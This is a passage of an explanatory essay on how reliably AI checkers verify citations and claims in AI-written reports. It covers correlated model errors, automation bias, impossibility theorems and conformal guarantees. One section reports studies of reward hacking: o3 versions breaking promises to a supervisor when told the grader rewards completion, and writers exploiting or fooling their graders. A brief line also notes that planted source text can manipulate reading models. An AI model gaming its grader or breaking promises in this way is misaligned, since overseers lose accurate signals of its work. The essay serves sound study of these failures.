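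Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated advice too much automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people skip their own verification most often when they have a lot to attend to. Anyone checking a long report with hundreds of citations is in that situation.

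Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission), according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For a reader like the clerk, omission is usually the greater danger, since she has no reason to open the source of a claim that passed. But people also stop using an aid that raises too many false alarms. At the base rates of an ordinary journal or conference, most flags from today's reference checkers are false, so the clerk could easily learn to ignore the few that matter.

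Recent experiments with AI answers support the objection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They left more of the wrong ones uncorrected when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed some errors in AI answers even though they knew the experiment's purpose.

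How well people check also depends on the form of the help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system's answers were right. Some had only the source document, some also got passages retrieved from it, and others got an explanation written by a language model. The explanation made people rely more on the AI system's answers and catch fewer of its errors, while the retrieved passages made them rely on the answers less. When an answer was a list or a summary, people judged it somewhat less accurately with either kind of help than with the document alone. This is discouraging for research reports, which are largely synthesis.

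The DeepFact results seem to point the other way, since the experts read a model's written reasons and still resisted 19 of the 23 bad corrections. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The experts knew the field, knew that the agent could be wrong and had money at stake on hidden tests. Most importantly, they had committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The clerk would normally see the checker's green ticks before she had thought about the claims, so she would probably give way to errors more often than the experts, who did so in 17 per cent of cases.

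Even so, people who over-rely on a checker can still miss fewer errors than they would alone. Suppose a careful person catches 60 per cent of bad citations and a checker catches 90 per cent. Of 50 bad citations, the person alone would miss 20. If both did their work and erred independently, only 2 would get through. If the person stopped looking and left the work to the checker, 5 would get through, which is still far fewer than 20. Automation bias is therefore a good reason not to count a tired person's glance as a second check, but it gives little reason to reject a checker that outperforms the person at the same task.

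The objection is stronger for things the checker doesn't test, such as whether the council's report leaves out important studies. If the clerk sees a page full of green ticks and concludes that the report is sound, she may never look for missing studies, and the council could be worse off than with no checker.

Having people decide first would protect against much of this, but it uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. In the DeepFact study, the unaided first round took 65.5 per cent of the experts' total effort on the test claims. FactReview's reviewers were so fast because they had the report from the start. Neither study compared the two orders, so they don't show how many errors a reviewer misses by reading the machine's verdicts first.

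## Do the checker and the writer make the same mistakes?

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. When specialists audited an AI agent's verdicts for DeepFact-Bench, the specialists and the agent were both wrong on some items, but only about as many as chance would produce. An AI checker and an AI writer have much more in common. They may come from the same developer, have learned from much the same text and search the same web pages. Their errors may therefore be correlated, meaning that they are both wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce. If so, the checker will tend to pass the claims that the writer got wrong.

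### How much a second check adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *m* of the bad citations in a report. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is then

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each bad citation scores 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it. Each checker's scores have a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and the covariance between the two sets of scores is the share of bad citations that both miss, minus *m*². Because the two variances are equal, the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

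If each checker misses 20 per cent of bad citations (*m* = 0.2), 4 per cent get past both when their errors are independent and 12 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (*r* = 0.5). In a report with 50 bad citations, the first checker would miss 10. The second would catch 8 of those 10 if its errors were independent of the first's, but only 4 if the correlation were 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to a writer and its checker. Suppose the writer gets 20 per cent of its claims wrong and the checker misjudges 20 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the checker passes 20 per cent of the writer's errors. If their errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, it passes 60 per cent. A checker that catches 80 per cent of errors in a test on other writers' work could therefore catch only 40 per cent in the reports it has to check.

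Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works through a case where half of the answers are initially wrong, each check misses 30 per cent of the errors, and the correlation between checks is *r* = 0.3. Of the answers that pass five checks, 4.7 per cent are wrong, compared with about 0.2 per cent if the checks were independent. These figures come from a mathematical model that assumes no false alarms, not from a test of real checkers, but the reason for the gap is general. Errors that survive four checks are mostly the kind this sort of checker misses, so the fifth check usually misses them too.

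When a system makes the writer try again until the checker passes the result, every error in the finished report is one the checker has already missed. Running the same checker again is therefore unlikely to find many of them.

### How often do language models err together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched, so that two accurate models wouldn't look alike just because both are usually right. On HELM, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging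 Face leaderboard, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. The researchers estimate that raising both models' accuracy from the average to one standard deviation above it adds about 13 points of agreement on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. Progress in AI may therefore make checkers more alike, but it also makes them miss fewer errors, which can matter more. If two checkers each miss 5 per cent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 3 per cent of errors get past both. That is fewer than the 4 per cent that get past two independent checkers that each miss 20 per cent.

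The researchers also used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. Each one overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Models can give the same wrong answer for reasons other than a shared fault. The question may have one tempting wrong answer that would also mislead people, or the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a related test and found seven questions where at least 36 chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right. Such cases were rare, however, and every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

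Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself, on a task much like a small support check. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

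*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

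A checker with a different design may not make different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing out any reasoning. These two and three ordinary language models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake 96.0 per cent of the time, against 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated nearly as many of the errors. Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the three language models saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

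This is weaker evidence about research claims than it looks, because for most of Jev's confident errors, the human graders had disagreed among themselves and may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Citing a paper that reports injuries rather than deaths is a much clearer error. But the study does suggest one way errors could spread between developers. Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some training examples, and one of the three judges was closely related to that model.

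### When a model checks its own work

The cheapest checker is the model that wrote the report. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts to see whether they judge their own output by the same standard they used to produce it. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it.

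In a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. The study covered only ten models, so this could easily reflect some other difference between them, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The finding is still plausible, because a model that uses the same wrong rule for writing and for checking will always agree with itself.

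Models can also miss an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same errors into either a model's answer or the user's message. Fourteen open models without built-in reasoning were, on average, 64.5 per cent less likely to recover from the error when it was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of that gap, so newer models that routinely question their own reasoning probably do better.

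Showing the report to a fresh copy of the model, as if somebody else had written it, works well for errors inserted on purpose but much less well for errors the model made itself. When Tsui presented models' own real mistakes to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. If a model makes a mistake because it has learned something false, a fresh copy will usually treat the same false claim as true.

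### Shared sources and contaminated databases

Even two models with nothing in common will make the same mistake if they read the same faulty page. Suppose the abstract of Marlow and Dietz's paper says that deaths fell by 40 per cent, but the table on page 12 shows that the figure is for injuries. A writer and a checker that both read only the abstract will agree on the wrong claim. A truth check can also fail if twenty news sites have copied one mistaken press release, because the search appears to find twenty confirmations. Someone can also plant text in a source to manipulate the models that read it, and this may mislead both the writer and the checker.

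Existence checks can also share the writer's mistakes. They work because an invented paper normally has no record in the databases, but invented papers can get into them. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly presented at a 2024 conference. Authors can copy entries like this in good faith, and each copy makes the paper look more real.

*GhostCite* (2026) also raises the possibility that future language models will learn invented references from the papers that contain them. A writer could then produce such a reference from memory, and a checker could find it in an index. *GhostCite* doesn't measure how often this happens. Crossref should be less exposed to this problem than an index built by collecting reference lists, because publishers register the works in it. A checker that requires a publisher's record would avoid most invented references,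 but would wrongly flag more real books, reports and older articles.

### Training a writer against its checker

Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the grader is a citation checker that accepts any source on the right topic, training will reward the model for citing such sources even when they don't support the claim.

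Suppose a writer makes 100 bad citations in every 1,000 and the checker catches 80 of them. If training removes those 80 and leaves the other 20, the reports are much better, but the checker catches none of the remaining errors. If training also leads the writer to make more of the errors the checker misses, the reports could get worse while their scores improve.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can come to act on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They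 then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Averaged across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader also rose over the training run. These were unreleased versions of a model that is now old, and none of the tests involved citations, so the percentages are weak evidence about current research systems. But the experiment shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it is told its grader rewards.

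There is also direct evidence that writers exploit weak graders. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this kind of training, describes models that learned to write medical answers. During training under a weak grader, the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend under a strong grader. Even so, other judges, who didn't use the grader's list of criteria, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts, which suggests that the list left out things that matter. A citation checker that scores only the claims in a report has the same limitation, because training against it gives the writer no reason to mention the six studies that found a smaller effect.

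A model trained against a grader doesn't always learn to exploit it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), researchers trained a model on criteria drawn from experts, and the improvement held up when two judges from other model families scored its answers without those criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly compares the training grader's scores with those of three strong models from different developers. If the training grader's scores rise faster than the others, the writer has probably learned something about its grader rather than about the task. But an outside judge can be fooled too. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers were using as their standard.

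### What reduces the overlap?

Using a checker from a different developer is the best-measured remedy. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 of the errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewers' misses. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song also reports that some of the Claude records cannot be verified.

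*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. The table puts these measurements into the formula, assuming that each checker misses 20 per cent of bad citations. All the correlations except Song's cover false alarms as well as misses, so they are only a rough guide to *r*.

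| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Bad citations both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 0.31 | 9.0% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Same family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 11.0% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20.0% |

A second checker catches a good part of what the first one misses, even if both come from the same model family. Using a checker from a different developer helps a little more, but the pair is still not close to independent. Whether two models share a developer also doesn't reliably predict how correlated they are, since the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

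Plain database lookups should share fewer errors with a model, because they don't rely on what the model has learned. The two-stage citation checker relied almost entirely on such lookups. Invented references are also unusually easy to catch by comparing models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references and searched for them in three databases. Only 16.5 per cent of the titles given by a single model had a match, against 87.4 per cent of those given by two models and 95.6 per cent of those given by three or more. Two models rarely invent the same title, because there are so many possible ones. But a misleading abstract tends to mislead every reader in the same direction. Naser's result therefore supports automatic checks that a reference exists, but it isn't evidence that models make different mistakes about what a source says.

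Han also recommends giving the checker different evidence from the writer. The argument is sound, since a checker that does its own search might find the table that contradicts the abstract, but it is theoretical, with no measured fall in *r* to support it. There is some indirect support from DeepFact-Bench, where results improved when one agent audited another and each had gathered its own evidence.

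Planted-error tests can show how alike the checker and the writer are, though they don't make them less alike. The planted errors must be ones the writer really makes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a suitable test for questions about medical images. Each model judges wrong answers from every model, including itself, without being told which model wrote them. This distinguishes a checker that is lenient with every model's mistakes from one that is lenient with its own. The test also needs repeating whenever the writer changes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a stronger writer's errors were harder for the same checker to catch, simply because they were subtler.

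Human reviewers share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the sentence pairs were equivalent to four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were equivalent to just over two. People and machines may share even fewer errors with each other. The DeepFact-Bench counts imply a correlation of about 0.02 between the specialists' unaided errors and the agent's, although with 143 items the true figure could be as high as 0.2.

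A person can therefore be a useful second check even if she is worse at the job than a machine. Suppose the first checker misses 20 per cent of bad citations. Adding another AI checker that also misses 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.39 between the two checkers' misses, leaves about 10 per cent uncaught. Adding a person who misses 40 per cent, but whose misses are independent of the first checker's, leaves 8 per cent. That advantage depends on her judging the citations before she sees the machine's verdicts.

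## Is there a proof that automatic checking must fail?

A second checker, human or machine, catches some of what the first one misses, and later models may do better than today's. Some researchers argue that automatic checking has a provable limit that no better model could overcome. Their theorems are sound, but they assume conditions very different from those of a checker reading a research report.

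### A detector that sees only true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem that bears most directly on checkers. In the paper's setup, every statement is either true or false, and *K* is the set of all true statements. The checker, called a detector, is given a collection of candidate sets that includes *K*, but not which candidate is *K*. The collection can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that someone could number the candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on. *G* is the set of all statements that a language model would assert. The detector must determine whether every statement in *G* is also in *K*, which would mean that the model never asserts anything false.

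An opponent gives the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually list every true one. After each statement, the detector can test whether particular statements belong to *G* or to any of the candidates, and then it guesses whether *G* is sound or contains an error. The guess can change any number of times, but it must be correct from some finite step onward.

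Suppose the "statements" are the natural numbers, and *K* is either all of them or just {1, …, *n*} for some *n*. Let *G* be all the natural numbers. Then *G* is sound if *K* is also all the natural numbers, and otherwise *G* contains errors, starting with *n* + 1.

The opponent lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued forever, *K* would be all the natural numbers, so the detector must at some point guess that *G* is sound. Suppose it does so after 57. The opponent then keeps repeating 57. If this continued forever, *K* would be {1, …, 57}, so the detector must at some point guess that *G* contains an error. As soon as it does, the opponent resumes counting from 58 until the detector again guesses that *G* is sound, and then repeats the latest number.

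No detector can succeed, however sophisticated it is and however long it runs. If its answer stops changing, the opponent continues what it is doing at that point, and the detector's final answer stays wrong forever. If its answer never stops changing, every natural number eventually appears in the list, so *G* was sound all along, but the detector never settled on that answer.

A true statement that falls outside a candidate shows that the candidate is too small, but no true statement can show that a candidate is too big. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists exactly when a program could identify *K* from the same list. One half of the proof treats each candidate as a model's output and runs the detector on it. The detector rules out the candidates that contain something false, and the examples rule out those that lack something true, which leaves only *K*. A reliable detector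 would therefore also solve the identification problem, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative". For example, *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that no program can identify *K* if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite one.

Some collections do allow detection. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. In the example, the set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside {1, …, *n*} for a large enough *n*. But suppose each candidate consists of some number *n* and every number above it. Then *n* alone is a tell-tale. The detector can guess that *K* starts at the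 smallest number it has seen, and this guess will eventually be right.

In this model, writing is easier than checking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite sets, a program can learn from the same kind of list to eventually produce only new true statements. The program only has to stay within some part of *K*, while the detector has to find where *K* ends.

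### What false examples change

Karbasi and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the list covers all statements and labels each as true or false, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector checks whether each statement labelled false belongs to *G*. If one does, *G* contains an error. Until then, the detector treats *G* as sound. In the number example with *K* = {1, …, 57}, the number 58 eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector finds the error.

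The positive result sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs, so the detector might go a million steps wrongly guessing that *G* is sound. The result also assumes that every label is correct. If one true statement in *G* were wrongly labelled false, the detector would report an error forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples are enough and what happens when some labels are wrong.

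The paper presents the result as support for expert feedback, but the proof requires only correct labels, which can come from any source. A database can show that a DOI belongs to a different paper, and rerunning a program can show that it does not produce the reported figure. Changing "40 per cent" to "60 per cent" in an accurate quotation creates a statement known to be false without any expert help.

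True statements can also replace false ones if they include denials. Suppose that for every statement, each candidate contains either the statement or its denial, but never both. Then no candidate can be part of a larger one, so the main obstacle disappears and true statements are enough. Real research literature contains many denials, such as "the study did not count injuries", but not nearly as many as this would require.

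### How far this is from checking a report

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, because the detector fails even with unlimited computing power and no false statements mixed in with the true ones. They add that the result holds even if the examples arrive at random rather than from an opponent. This is a fair answer to the objection that the opponent is unrealistic, but other assumptions in the model make the detector's job harder than a real checker's.

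The biggest difference is that the detector can't look anything up. It can check what the candidates contain and what the model would output, but not whether a given statement is true. A real checker chooses a claim and searches for evidence about it. If the detector could check statements against a reliable source, it could go through them all in turn and build its own labelled list, and the positive result would apply.

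The theorem also concerns everything a model could ever say, whereas a report with 300 claims is finite. For a finite *G*, the impossibility disappears even without false examples. The detector can guess that the report contains an error until all 300 claims have appeared among the true statements. This happens after a finite time if every claim is true, and never happens if one is false. The method wouldn't help a council clerk who needs an answer before a vote next week, but it shows that the impossibility depends on the output being unlimited. The theorem is more relevant to someone who wants to certify that a writing system will never make a mistake.

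Few people need a certificate that strong, because a low error rate is usually enough. In the model, though, a single false statement among a billion true ones counts as failure. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the share of errors exceeds a threshold. That change alone wouldn't make detection possible in the number example, because *G* is either entirely true or almost entirely false, and the detector still can't distinguish the two cases. The detector would also need some way to test a sample of statements. Estimating an error rate would then be an ordinary statistical problem.

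### Arguments from undecidability

An older kind of argument starts from questions that no computer program can always answer. Karpowicz (2025) summarises several versions in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. In one, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) draw on Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its own answers because its training data is incomplete. They also argue that a model that could detect all its own errors could solve the halting problem.

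The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the claim "this program will stop", then runs forever if the verdict is "true" and stops if it is "false". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the halting problem to prove that every language model must answer infinitely many questions of this kind wrongly.

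Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a related method called diagonalisation. Applied to checkers, the method numbers all the checkers and all the claims, then defines a world in which claim 1 is true if checker 1 labels it false, and false if checker 1 labels it true. The truth of claim 2 is defined from checker 2's label in the same way, and so on, so every checker is wrong about at least one claim in this world. Xu and colleagues extend the method to make every model wrong infinitely often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that adding a second model to correct the first doesn't help, since the theorem applies to the second model too.

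These proofs show that no checker can be right about everything, but they don't show how often a checker will be wrong about speed limits. The diagonal argument constructs its truths from the checkers' own mistakes, and there is no reason to think that the facts about road deaths are like that. A checker can also make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely be wrong. If it erred only on claims 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make only seven mistakes in the first million claims. Karpowicz cites a 2025 result by Suzuki and colleagues that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data is good and plentiful enough, which is consistent with all the impossibility proofs.

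A checker can also decline to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a dilemma in which a model facing an undecidable question must either refuse, which makes it incomplete, or answer and risk being wrong. Refusing is a good option for a checker, because it can flag the claim as unknown. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean works in much the same way. No program can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but the kernel can check any complete proof it is given. Undecidability rules out a checker that always reaches the right verdict, but it allows one that passes only the claims it can establish.

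The argument from incomplete training data is weaker, since a checker that searches for evidence isn't limited to what it learned in training. None of these arguments favours human checking. Turing's theorem covers every step-by-step procedure, including one a person carries out with pencil and paper, and nobody knows of another way for people to solve the halting problem.

Karpowicz proves less than his title suggests. He treats the parts of a language model as sources that each hold some knowledge and compete to shape the answer. When the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can have all four of these properties: honest reports from the parts, no more confidence than the parts supply, a contribution from every relevant part, and the best answer that the available knowledge allows. In related results about how models combine probabilities, he measures the excess confidence,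 but he stresses that it doesn't make an answer false. In his worked example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox" but still has excess confidence.

He also distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether a given body of evidence supports it. In the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that an answer is true. Support depends only on the answer and the evidence, and he proves conditions under which a program can check it. This result does not make truth any easier to check.

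### When the judge is no better than the writer

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit that matters more in practice. The limit is on how much human labelling an AI judge can save when someone measures how often another model is right.

Suppose a checker judges 100,000 claims, and people establish the truth about 500 of them. Comparing the checker's verdicts with the truth on those 500 gives an estimate of its bias, which the researchers can subtract from its score for the full set. The result is correct on average, and it may be more precise than an estimate from the 500 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that, however many claims the checker judges, *n* true labels can be worth at most

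*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the checker agrees with the truth no more often than the writer is right (and at least half the time). In that case, the checker can save at most half of the labels.

A checker can easily fall under this limit. Suppose 5 per cent of citations are bad, and a checker catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones. It agrees with the truth on 90 per cent of citations, while the writer is right on 95 per cent. ρ² is about 0.25, so 750 labels with the checker are about as informative as 1,000 without it. Suppose instead that, in every 1,000 citations, the checker catches all 50 bad ones and wrongly flags only 50 good ones. It is then as accurate as the writer, but ρ² is only 0.47.

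This problem is worse when the writer is good, because false alarms alone can make the checker less accurate than the writer. If 2 per cent of references are bad, the two-stage reference checker, even at its best score, classifies about 96 per cent of all references correctly, while the writer gets 98 per cent right.

High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a fair ranking either. A checker that agrees with the truth 95 per cent of the time can overrate one writer by 5 percentage points and underrate another by 5. Without true labels, it can reliably rank two writers only if their scores differ by more than 10 points.

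Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbot replies. The possible saving stayed below half unless a leading model of the time judged a much weaker one. The saving grew somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no, but it didn't pass the limit when the judge was weaker than the model it judged. The theorem doesn't depend on the age of the models tested, which are now old.

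The limit is looser when checking work is much easier than producing it. If the checker makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the writer, each true label could be worth up to 20. The theorem also applies to human judges who are less accurate than the writer, as Dorner and colleagues note about poorly instructed crowdworkers. A person's verdicts can count as true labels only if they are correct, and the specialists who missed many planted errors show that this is hard to achieve.

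The theorem concerns only how many labels it takes to measure a writer's average score. A checker that doesn't reduce that number can still catch many bad citations, and each one it catches helps the reader.

### Dropping claims until a guarantee holds

Theory also offers guarantees. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to trim a model's answers until a chosen share of them contain no false claims. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. Goo and colleagues use the same method, but to set the share of bad citations that a checker catches.

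Their program splits an answer into small claims and scores each one. In the best-performing version, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score depends on how many of them contain it. To set the threshold, people first label the claims in a set of example answers as true or false. Suppose one example has four claims, with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the claim that scored 2 is false. To remove it, the program must set the cut-off for this answer at 2 and drop every claim that scored 2 or less, including a true one that scored 1.

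The program works out a cut-off for each example, sorts the cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks one with the same formula that Goo and colleagues use. With nine examples and an accepted error rate of 20 per cent, it picks the eighth and applies it to every new answer. If a new answer is of the same kind as the examples, the cut-off it needs will be no higher than this in eight cases out of ten, and in those cases the program drops every false claim. If the model repeats the same false claim in all five extra answers, the guarantee still holds, but the cut-off rises and the program drops more true claims.

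Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets, labelling the answers themselves. For short biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from less than a third to about 80 per cent. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised it from 78 to 93 per cent. Some answers lost all their information. A biography of a Colombian high jumper was reduced to a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

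Like Goo and colleagues' guarantee, this one depends on new cases resembling the examples. If someone sets the threshold on reports about transport policy and then uses it for gene therapy, where the model makes more confident mistakes, the threshold will tend to be too low, and more than 20 per cent of the new answers will keep a false claim. The same can happen when a developer updates the writing system.

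The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even when answers on some topics are much less reliable. If 98 per cent of trimmed answers on well-documented topics are right and 62 per cent on obscure ones, an even mix still meets an 80 per cent guarantee. With few examples, the share of correct answers also varies by chance. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, that share had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

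For research reports, I think the bigger weakness is that the method counts an empty answer as correct. It could keep the claim that deaths fell by 40 per cent and drop the less certain claim that six other studies found a smaller effect. The council would then be misled even though every remaining sentence was true.

Dropping claims one at a time can also break an argument whose steps depend on each other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to such reasoning with a map of which claims follow from which. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes a correct map, which may not be available in practice.

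The examples available determine which guarantee is possible. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) set their threshold using only questions that a model answers correctly. With enough of these questions, they can limit the false alarm rate, but they can't guarantee anything about missed errors. Goo and colleagues can guarantee a detection rate because they start from citations that people have judged bad. As in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, good examples alone can't show how many errors a checker will miss.

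### What theory rules out

Theory rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every possible claim. It also rules out any general method for certifying, from true statements alone, that a system will never say anything false. Neither result sets a minimum error rate for the claims in an ordinary report, so neither shows that a machine must do worse than a careful person. Eigner and colleagues may well be right that no algorithm can always tell whether a check addressed the claim its author meant, but people can't always tell either. We therefore need measurements to decide whether a machine's approval of a claim is good enough to rely on.

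The theorems do show that the measurement needs some source of truth besides the checker. The detector needs examples labelled as false or a way to look things up, estimating the judge's bias requires true labels, and a conformal threshold needs labelled cases like the new ones. A database, an experiment or a proof can supply some of these. For claims that rest on judgment, most of the labels will have to come from people, though only a sample of the claims needs labelling.

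## What do courts, archives and conferences require?

Courts, archives and conferences already receive unchecked AI output, so they can't wait for someone to measure how reliable automated checkers are. Some of their rules require a correct result, some require reasonable care, and others require a particular act, such as reading the source. A good checker can help with correct results and may form part of reasonable care, but it can't satisfy a rule that requires a person to read the source.

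### Reasonable care under Rule 11

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a civil filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule doesn't specify what the inquiry must include.

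The signer's duty is personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge could punish only the lawyer who had signed, not the lawyer's firm. In a 1991 case about a company that had signed its own court papers, the Court called the signer's responsibility "personal, nondelegable". A 1993 amendment made firms share the liability in most cases, but the signer's duty remains.

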